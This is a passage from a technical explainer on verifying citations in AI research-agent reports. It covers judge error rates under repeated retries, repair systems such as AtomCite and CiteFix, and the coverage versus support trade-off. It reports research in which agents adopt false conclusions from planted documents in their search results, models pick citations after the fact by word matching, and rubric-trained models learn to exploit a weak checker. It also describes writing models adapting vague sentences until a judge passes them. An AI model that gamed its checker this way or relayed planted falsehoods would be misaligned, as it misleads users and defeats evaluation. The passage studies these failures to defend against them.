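Rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule requires a citation for every sentence and another requires every citation to support its sentence. If no source supports a sentence, the model can satisfy the first rule only by breaking the second. Unless the model is allowed to delete the sentence, it will alternate between breaking one rule and breaking the other until it reaches the retry limit.

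DSPy no longer supports assertions. DSPy's *Output Refinement* names two replacements, both introduced in version 2.6. `BestOfN` runs a step up to N times, scores each output with a function the developer supplies, and stops at the first output that reaches a chosen threshold. `Refine` does the same but also has a model write feedback on each failed attempt for use in the next prompt.

`BestOfN` returns the highest-scoring output even if none reaches the threshold. It is therefore a soft constraint, and a developer who used it in place of `Assert` would also need to check the final output's score. Otherwise, a report with an invented citation could reach the reader.

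Whether to use a hard constraint depends mainly on how often the check is wrong. A lookup in the evidence log is almost never wrong, so the system can safely refuse to release a report with an unknown identifier. But if a judge model checking support wrongly rejects 10% of sound claims, and its errors are independent, a report with 20 sound claims passes in full only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of the time, and one with 200 passes less than one time in a billion. A support check therefore works better as a trigger for repairs than as a condition that every claim must meet at once.

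### Letting the model check its own addresses

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao and colleagues tested how well models repair invented addresses when they can check them. Three models answered 435 expert questions with access to urlhealth, the tool that tries to open an address and looks for an archived copy. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could search the web and call the tool while they wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer first and checked it in a separate step, because Google's interface didn't allow both at once.

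| Model | Failed without the tool | Failed with the tool | Could not be classified | Median rounds | Most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 4 | 8 |

All three models improved a great deal, but the exact figures are uncertain. In the paper's detailed counts, 2.4% of GPT-5.1's addresses were dead or likely invented, compared with 0.7% of Gemini's and 0.5% of Claude's. Those counts include every address a model proposed, even any it later dropped, which could explain why GPT-5.1's figure is higher than 0.6%. It is less clear why Claude's is lower than 0.8%. GPT-5.1's starting rate is also oddly high, at nearly twice the model's 8.5% on the full set of questions, even though urlhealth counts fewer kinds of error as failures.

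The addresses that the tool couldn't classify limit this method, because a model could avoid failures by citing more sites that block automated requests. That doesn't seem to have happened here. The share of unclassifiable addresses fell from about 20% before the models had the tool to about 18% afterwards.

The experiment measured only whether the addresses work. A model that replaces an invented address with a real one may choose a page that doesn't support the claim, so each replacement still needs a support check.

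In a preliminary run, the smaller model GPT-5 nano called the tool but didn't act on the results. It kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented ones persisted through up to 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the addresses still failed. Rao and colleagues conclude that a model needs competence in using the tool as well as access to it.

A developer can also have code keep a list of rejected addresses and remove any that reappear, so the reader never sees them even if the model mishandles the tool's results. The same code can end the loop when the model proposes the same address twice, because further rounds are unlikely to help.

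### Moving, rewriting or deleting

Repair methods differ mainly in what they can change. *CiteFix* replaces a citation with one that matches the claim better in wording or meaning. *RARR* searches for evidence and revises claims that lack support. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares both with its own system, which can move a citation, delete the claim or flag it.

AtomCite checks answers about scanned documents in which each claim cites a page. It reads both the image of the cited page and the text that recognition software extracted from it. If the page supports the claim, it keeps the citation. If not, it looks at the two pages on either side and moves the citation to one that supports the claim. If none does, it deletes the claim. When the image and the extracted text give contradictory results, it keeps the claim and flags it. The designers' rule is that "uncertainty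 must never silently delete content or grant it false authority".

The researchers tested the methods on 318 sound citations and 610 to which they had added faults. Of the faulty citations, 362 cited the wrong page, 113 had only partial support, 82 belonged to fabricated claims and 53 to claims with an altered value. The researchers ran AtomCite with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

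| Method | Citation precision (34.3% before repair) | Correct claims kept | Faults acted on | Right page found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtomCite, three models | 87.0–89.9% | 91.8–92.5% | 94.1–95.4% | 67.7–72.9% |
| CiteFix | 50.3% | 100% | 54.9% | 80.5% |
| RARR | 36.8% | 94.0% | 15.7% | 0% |

CiteFix found the right page more often than AtomCite, but it can't delete anything, so every fabricated claim stayed in. RARR rewrites the text, which doesn't help when the claim is true and only the page number is wrong, and its edits damaged 6% of the correct claims. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both systems because Qian and colleagues had to reimplement CiteFix and adapt RARR, a system designed for ordinary text.

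AtomCite's precision also comes with a loss of true claims that the table doesn't show. For 31% of the citations to a wrong page, the right page was more than two pages away, outside the range that AtomCite searches, so it deletes those claims even though the document supports them. That would be about 110 true claims in this test. The column for correct claims kept doesn't seem to include them, because their original citations were wrong.

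When Qian and colleagues widened the search to as many as five pages on either side, AtomCite was no better at judging the original citations and moved them to the right page less reliably. A wider search gives the system more chances to find a page that only seems to support the claim.

Moving citations was even harder when models had made the mistakes on their own. The researchers collected such mistakes from six models, and two people checked the disputed cases. AtomCite acted on at least 97% of the confirmed errors, but it found the right page for only 51% to 59% of the citations that it should have moved. Some of the pages counted as wrong may also support the claim, since the benchmark's list of right pages is incomplete. Still, a moved citation needs another check.

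The test set also favours deletion, because two thirds of its citations are faulty. Suppose a better report has 100 claims, five of them faulty. At the same rates, AtomCite would deal with nearly all five but also lose about eight of the 95 sound claims. Qian and colleagues recommend that a person review deletions when the stakes are high.

### What a repair can damage elsewhere

In step 6 of the loop, the model can change only the faulty sentence, because research agents do a lot of damage when they rewrite whole reports. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had five deep research agents write reports on 266 questions and then revise them. Each question came with a checklist of points that a good report should cover.

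The agents received three kinds of request: to add a point that the report had missed, to change the format, such as by adding bullet points, or to reflect on the report and revise it, with no further details.

The agents carried out more than 90% of the requests to add a missing point, but their revisions also damaged existing content. The researchers measured this with a *break rate*, the share of points covered at least partly in the first draft that the revised draft covered less well. It averaged 31% after a request for new content and 21% after a request about format, which shouldn't have affected the content.

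When OpenAI's agent added a missing point, the share of its cited claims supported by their sources also fell, by 10 to 17 percentage points depending on the question set. The vaguest request, to reflect on the report, caused the largest losses. For Perplexity's agent, it lowered the share by 56 to 67 points, mostly because 68% of the revised reports had no citations left. A developer who responds to a failed check with "please improve your report" could therefore lose the citations that had passed.

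Further rounds of revision undid earlier repairs. On a smaller set of 75 questions, the agents revised their reports three times, each time after a request to add a different missing point. Perplexity's agent had satisfied 90% of the requests after the first revision. After the third, only 66% of the requests from all three rounds were still satisfied, even though the earlier requests remained in the prompt. A system that rewrites the whole report would have to recheck every claim after each rewrite.

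Chen, Li and colleagues tried two remedies on two of the agents. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the request into a step-by-step plan of edits, with an instruction to change nothing else. In the other, a separate model with a search tool revised the report. The table shows the results for requests about a missing point.

| Method | OpenAI: break rate | OpenAI: change in supported citations | DR Tulu: break rate | DR Tulu: change in supported citations |
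|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 29.6% | −22.2 points | 25.6% | −4.1 points |
| Plan of edits | 16.1% | −26.3 points | 14.1% | +1.3 points |
| Separate model | 10.7% | −30.4 points | 9.5% | −8.4 points |

The separate model preserved the most content but lost more supported citations than any of the alternatives. A developer who checked only whether the revised report still covered every topic would have chosen it and made the citations worse.

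Both remedies relied on a model to reproduce the parts of the report that shouldn't change. If code replaces one sentence, the others stay identical. The researchers didn't test this, and a report patched in many places may read badly. If a full rewrite is unavoidable, it is probably better to list all the faults in one request, because the agents broke less of their reports when a request named several missing points than when it named one.

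These break rates may not apply directly to citation repairs, since fixing one source is a narrower request than adding new content. The main test also used fairly small models, including o4-mini for OpenAI's agent and GPT-4.1 mini for another. The larger o3 agent still broke 19.1% of the covered points after a request for new content, but the researchers could afford to test it on only ten questions.

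### The danger of retrying until something passes

Repeated attempts make a judge's errors more likely to reach the report. Suppose a claim has no support anywhere, and the writing model keeps submitting new versions of it. If the judge wrongly accepts each version with probability $f$, and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of $n$ versions is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

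With $f = 0.15$ and five attempts, this is $1 - 0.85^5$, or about 56%. An error rate of 15% is realistic. When Qian and colleagues asked models for a verdict in a single call, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 14.9% of the unsupported claims and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 22.8%. With AtomCite's separate steps, the rate was 5% to 6%.

| Judge's false-pass rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
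|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% |
| 23% | 23% | 54% | 73% | 93% |

In the earlier example, a report has 200 claims, 40 of them unsupported, and the judge misses 15% of unsupported claims and rejects 10% of sound ones. After a single check, 150 claims pass, six of them unsupported. If the model gets up to five attempts at every claim, and no source exists for any of the 40, the judge eventually accepts nearly all of the 160 sound claims but also about 22 of the unsupported ones. The share of claims that pass rises from 75% to 91%, but the share of passed claims that are unsupported triples, from 4% to 12%.

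Real attempts are not independent, which can make the result better or worse. If the model resubmits the same sentence and the judge always gives the same verdict, the chance of a false pass stays at 15%. The judge's errors may also depend on the topic. A judge that misinterprets percentages will accept one kind of bad claim every time, but may catch other kinds no matter how often the model rewrites them.

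Feedback can raise the chance of a false pass with each attempt. The model sees why the judge rejected each version, so it can learn to write vaguer sentences or copy more of the source's wording without fixing the fault. If the chance rose from 15% to 20%, 25%, 30% and 35% over five attempts, the total chance of a false pass would be 77%, compared with 56% if it stayed at 15%. `Refine` seems particularly vulnerable to this because the model that writes the feedback also sees the scoring function's code. One of DSPy's examples uses `Refine` with a model that judges an answer's factual accuracy, and allows three attempts.

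Feedback also helps with honest repairs. If a source exists, a clear description of the fault makes the model more likely to find it. But the judge returns the same "accepted" whether or not the repair is honest.

Allowing many attempts is harmless when the check can't be wrong. Another of DSPy's examples allows 50 attempts at a summary of about 75 words, and the code counts the words. But if a judge wrongly passes 15% of unsupported claims, 50 independent attempts would get one accepted 99.97% of the time.

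The loop at the start of this section limits the danger partly by allowing only two repairs, so the first judge checks at most three versions of a claim. With a false-pass rate of 15%, an unsupported claim has a 39% chance of getting through. A different judge then checks the claim once. If it has the same error rate and makes its mistakes independently, the chance falls to about 6%, and two or three of the 40 unsupported claims would remain. The true number is probably higher, since different models share some of their errors. If the second judge rejects 10% of sound claims, the code would also delete about 16 of the 160 sound claims. The second judge's verdicts must never go back to the writing model, or the model could adapt its sentences to that judge too.

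The loop also lets the model delete a claim. If the model must always reply with a cited claim, then when it has no source it has to invent one or overstate what an existing one supports. The placeholder experiment by Jha and colleagues suggests that giving the model an honest alternative helps. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't reward the model for the number of claims it keeps after a failed check.

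### When to withhold the report

The system should withhold some reports even after the loop has finished. The clearest case is a report that still contains an unknown identifier, because that means the code itself has failed. It should also withhold a report if the system reached its time or spending limit before rechecking the last changes, or if most pages didn't load, since a broken connection would leave nearly every claim unverified.

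A harder case is a report whose answer depends on a claim that the system has deleted or couldn't verify. Suppose the councillor's report recommends closing the streets, and the only evidence on injuries is in the newspaper article that didn't load. Eight of the nine claims might be sound, but the recommendation would still be unsupported. A threshold such as "release if 80% of claims pass" would let this report through. The developer can have the model list the claims each conclusion depends on, and withhold the report if any of them was deleted or couldn't be verified, although the model may leave some claims off the list.

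When the system withholds a report, it can still send the councillor the verified claims with an explanation of what it couldn't establish, and pass the full draft to a human reviewer. If the report will guide a medical or legal decision, it may be safer to send nothing until the reviewer has finished.

The reviewer needs a record of what happened to each claim. For the narrowed claim in the example, it could look like this:

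| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim | Injuries fell by 23% across the town |
| Final claim | Injuries fell by 23% near the schools |
| Source | The council's evaluation, with its address, the time of the download and a stored copy |
| Passage | "Injuries fell by 23% near the schools and rose by 4% on nearby streets." |
| Fault | The source doesn't report a fall for the whole town |
| Attempts | One repair, with the text of every rejected version |
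| Verdicts | Both judges' verdicts and reasons, with the name and version of each model |

The system should keep the same record for deleted claims, so that the reviewer can restore any that were sound. The judges' reasons are worth keeping too, since the specialists in the *DeepFact* experiment judged claims better when they could review an agent's reasons.

A reviewer with little time should first check the claims that the report's conclusions depend on, then the deletions and any claim that passed only after a repair. Reading the stored passage matters more than reading the verdict. In this example, both judges correctly accepted the narrowed claim, but the passage also shows that injuries rose on nearby streets, which the councillor would want to know.

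## What can still be wrong with a report that passes every check?

A report can mislead its reader even when every citation is real and supports its claim. The source may be wrong. The assistant may have decided what to write and then looked for a page to support it. The report may leave out whatever the assistant couldn't support. And if developers trained the model against an automatic checker, it may have learned to write whatever that checker accepts.

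### When the source is wrong

A support check passes a false claim if the cited page contains the same error. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how easily such a page can change a report's conclusion. For each of the 100 tasks in *DeepResearch Bench*, they chose a conclusion and confirmed by hand that it was false, using official records, primary sources or peer-reviewed papers. A model then wrote credible-looking documents supporting these conclusions, and the researchers inserted them into the agents' search results without publishing them on the web.

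The agents were DeerFlow and WebThinker, two open-source research systems, each running on three different models. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it. Without the documents, no report did. With one document, 54.7% did on average. More documents added little, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three. (The 0% means that no agent made that particular error unaided. The reports may have contained others.)

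The timing made a much larger difference:

| When the documents appeared | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| In the first search | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 44.2% |
| At the end of the last search, just before the final writing | 85.5% |

These runs used up to three documents each, so the 85.5% doesn't measure the effect of a single late document. An agent that finds a bad page early may still find evidence that contradicts it, but one that finds the page at the end has no searches left. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring another search whenever an important claim rests on a source found late.

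Documents styled as research papers also persuaded the agents more often than those styled as social media posts (61.0% of runs versus 37.5%). A document's place in the search results made almost no difference. Google's Gemini agent adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. It received the documents as files, which it may have been more or less likely to accept than pages from its own searches.

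Zhu and colleagues didn't run citation checks on the reports. A support check would have accepted any claim that matched the documents. An existence check would probably have caught the documents, but only because nobody had published them. A misleading page on the open web would pass that check because it has a working address.

The agents adopted conclusions from documents that their own models had judged misleading when asked in a separate check. The researchers kept a document only if five models with search tools all judged it misleading, and those five included the three that ran the agents.

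The researchers tried two defences on DeerFlow. The first was a prompt telling the agent to treat information as unverified until a primary source or several independent sources confirmed it. The second was another agent, running on the same model, that searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report and corrected or removed the claims that failed the check.

| Defence | False conclusions adopted, range across three models |
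|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Prompt | 37–57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped, but the results depended heavily on the model. With Intern-S1-Pro, 62% of reports still contained the false conclusion when both defences were used. That was slightly more than with either defence alone, though the difference is small enough that it could be chance. The checking agent also searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could find the misleading document again and take it as confirmation.

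A developer can exclude the original source from the second search, but it is harder to exclude pages that repeat it. If three news sites report the same faulty press release, they look like three independent sources.

### Sources found after the answer

A model may write an answer it knows from its training and then cite a page that supports it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this *post-rationalization* in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They count a citation as *correct* if its source supports the claim, and as *faithful* only if the model also retrieved that source and the source causally influenced what the model wrote.

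Suppose a model writes that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a page that says so. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the model used the page to produce the answer, and the text looks the same either way.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding irrelevant text to a passage could change which passage a model cites. Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer with citations, answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a few words from a cited statement, added them to a different passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures exclude the roughly one-third of answers in which the original statement didn't reappear.

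That experiment had no control run to show how often the model would have cited those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control run and repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they altered relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on one based on other web pages.

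The control mattered for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the added words, the model cited all of these passages somewhere in its new answer. With the added words, it cited 79% to 90% of them, which could be mistaken for a strong effect if there were no control.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the cartoon instead.

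Khan and Bhuyan's test measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, which is narrower than their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. The test doesn't detect a model that answers from memory and keeps its original citation. A good support check would also reject the cartoon, because a four-word fragment doesn't establish who played the Joker in the film. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models sometimes choose citations by matching words, but it doesn't count citations that are correct but unfaithful.

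Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may simply have been following instructions. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the words. They haven't checked by hand how often this explains the result.

For a reader checking one claim, it hardly matters whether the assistant added the citation during or after writing. If the council's evaluation reports a 23% fall in injuries, it supports that figure even if the assistant cited it afterwards. People also look up references for things they already know. Wallat and colleagues consider citations added after writing unfaithful by design. That seems too strong for Anthropic's CitationAgent, which works on a report drafted from retrieved material.

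Whether an assistant read its sources before or after reaching its conclusion matters more when a reader takes the list of sources as a sign of how it got there. Suppose eight towns have evaluated their school streets, and five found fewer injuries while three found no change. An assistant that starts from the conclusion that school streets reduce injuries might search for support and cite only the five, and every citation would pass. An assistant that read all eight evaluations before writing would be more likely to mention the other three.

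If the council corrects its figure from 23% to 13%, an assistant that relies on memory instead of the evaluation may still report 23% and cite an older page. A developer can test for this by changing the figure in a stored copy of the source and running the assistant again. If the claim stays the same, it probably came from the model's memory or another source. Each claim needs an extra run, so the test is more practical for a sample of claims than for a whole report.

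### A perfect score for saying less

Suppose one report on school streets makes 40 claims, and its sources support 30 of them. A shorter report makes 12 claims, and its sources support all 12. The shorter report scores 100% and the longer one 75%, but the shorter report gives its reader 18 fewer supported claims.

As with citation recall, a report loses no points for leaving a claim out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that scores for factual accuracy also miss claims too vague to check. "Some towns have seen improvements" is much easier to support than "Injuries fell by 23%", but much less useful. A system that narrows or deletes every claim that fails a check tends to produce vague or incomplete reports.

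The assistant can also raise the longer report's score from 75% to 83% by adding 20 easily supported claims, such as that the council maintains local roads, while leaving the ten unsupported claims in place.

A report can also cite sources for minor details but not for the fact the user asked for. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer cited sources for the book's title and for the fact that it is a novel, but not for "three months". A program that only checks that every sentence has a citation would pass this answer.

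Omissions can also distort comparisons between models. One of the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested declined to answer 52% of the questions in one set, compared with 37% for the model it was built from. If it mostly skipped questions whose answers were hardest to cite, its citations would look better than they are.

A developer therefore needs to report support together with *coverage*, the share of the important points that the report addresses with supported claims:

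$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{claims in the report}} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{points addressed by supported claims}}{\text{points a good answer needs}}$$

Suppose a road safety specialist lists 20 points the councillor needs to know, such as injuries before and after the closures, traffic on nearby streets, and the cost. Several claims may address the same point.

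| | Longer report | Shorter report |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 40 | 12 |
| Supported claims | 30 | 12 |
| Support | 75% | 100% |
| Points addressed, out of 20 | 16 | 7 |
| Coverage | 80% | 35% |

The longer report isn't necessarily better, because the councillor can't tell which ten claims lack support. For advice on the dose of a medicine, the shorter one might be safer. But there is usually a third option, which is to delete the claims that a judge rejects from the longer report. If the judge catches 85% of the unsupported claims and accepts 90% of the sound ones, about 27 sound claims and one or two unsupported ones remain. A developer who compared only support scores would still choose the shorter report, even though the filtered one has about 95% support and more than twice as many sound claims.

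The list of points used to measure coverage has to include evidence on both sides, or a one-sided report like many of those in *DeepTRACE* could reach full coverage. Someone other than the writing model should draw up the list before the research starts, so that the model can't leave off whatever it failed to find.

### Training against the checker

Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to teach it to cite faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. Two of the agents moved their citations to altered passages about as often as the original model did. The third did so 3 points more often on the one set of questions where the difference was clear. The test would probably have detected a change of about 7 points. However, all the models worked from five fixed passages,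 so the test doesn't show how the agents cite when they run their own searches.

A developer might therefore reward good citations directly, but that takes an automatic checker, and the model can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. During training, a checking model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward depended on those decisions.

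The researchers also showed the answers to a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on the training. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the checker had newly credited and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the checker credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous measurement, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If the checker newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and all three panel models reject 65 of them, $E$ is 65%.

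| Checker used in training | Agreement with the panel (medical, science) | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker checker, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, most of the apparent new progress was false. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The stronger checker reduced the problem considerably but didn't remove it. The researchers ran each setup only once, and the panel is made up of models, which can also be wrong.

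The experiment graded answers against rubrics and didn't test citations, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for a model trained against a support judge. In about a third of the checkers' errors, they gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. In another third, they accepted something the answer never stated, and in most of the rest, they accepted related content in place of what the criterion required. A support judge could make the same mistakes with a source that backs half a claim or only discusses the same topic, though it might make fewer because comparing one claim with one passage is a narrower task.

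When a system retries a claim until the judge passes it, an unsupported claim can get through because the judge makes a mistake. A model trained to pass the same judge may learn to produce such claims in every report it writes. If the developer then tests the finished system with that judge, the scores will look excellent even if the model has learned to do this. A different judge, or preferably a person reading a sample, has to do the final test.

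Khan and Bhuyan suggest a reward that doesn't need a judge. During training, a program would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage and penalise the model if its citation moved to that passage. But in their experiment the words always came at the end of a passage, so a model trained that way might get around the penalty by learning to ignore endings.

A better checker also can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After a model received medical training with the stronger checker, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct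 or leaving something out.

Rewarding support alone encourages short answers that avoid difficult points, but rewarding coverage can be just as harmful because it encourages long answers with more errors. Counting citations also creates an incentive to write more, as Naboulsi's artificial grader did by favouring answers with many citations.

### How citation checks compare with other checks

Ding and colleagues rank eight ways of verifying research agents' output. They ask whether passing a check shows that a claim is true, and how easily a system could pass without being right.

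| Rank | Check | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A formal proof checker | Mathematics |
| 2 | Tests that run the result | Programming |
| 3 | A physical experiment or simulation | Automated laboratories |
| 4 | Comparison with cited sources | Deep research |
| 5 | A learned reward or other stand-in | Systems that improve their own score |
| 6 | A human expert's judgment | Work shared between people and AI |
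| 7 | Agreement between agents, or their logs | Systems with several agents |
| 8 | A model's own judgment | Automatic grading |

They place citation checks above human experts because an agent can influence an expert's judgment, for example with a persuasive but wrong explanation.

The main objection is that a support check is also a judgment. A lookup in the evidence log is about as dependable as a software test, but a check that the page supports a claim belongs near the bottom of the table if a model decides and in sixth place if a person does. Ding and colleagues note that even models trained for this decision level off at an F1 score of about 80%. They also recommend ranking the check behind each claim rather than the whole system, which would justify splitting citation checks in two.

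Fourth place also seems high by the survey's own standard of truth, since Ding and colleagues accept that a correctly cited source doesn't make a conclusion correct. Their discussion of the weakest kinds of check includes medical agents that tie their conclusions to evidence, which is very similar to citing sources.

Misleading sources can get past citation checks fairly easily. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a single misleading document changed the conclusion of more than half the reports. A specialist might have recognised some of those conclusions as false, but specialists also miss a great deal, as those in the *DeepFact* experiment did when they worked alone.

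Ranking the two on one scale may be a mistake, because they catch different faults. A road safety specialist could notice that the councillor's report omits traffic on nearby streets, but probably wouldn't open all 200 sources.
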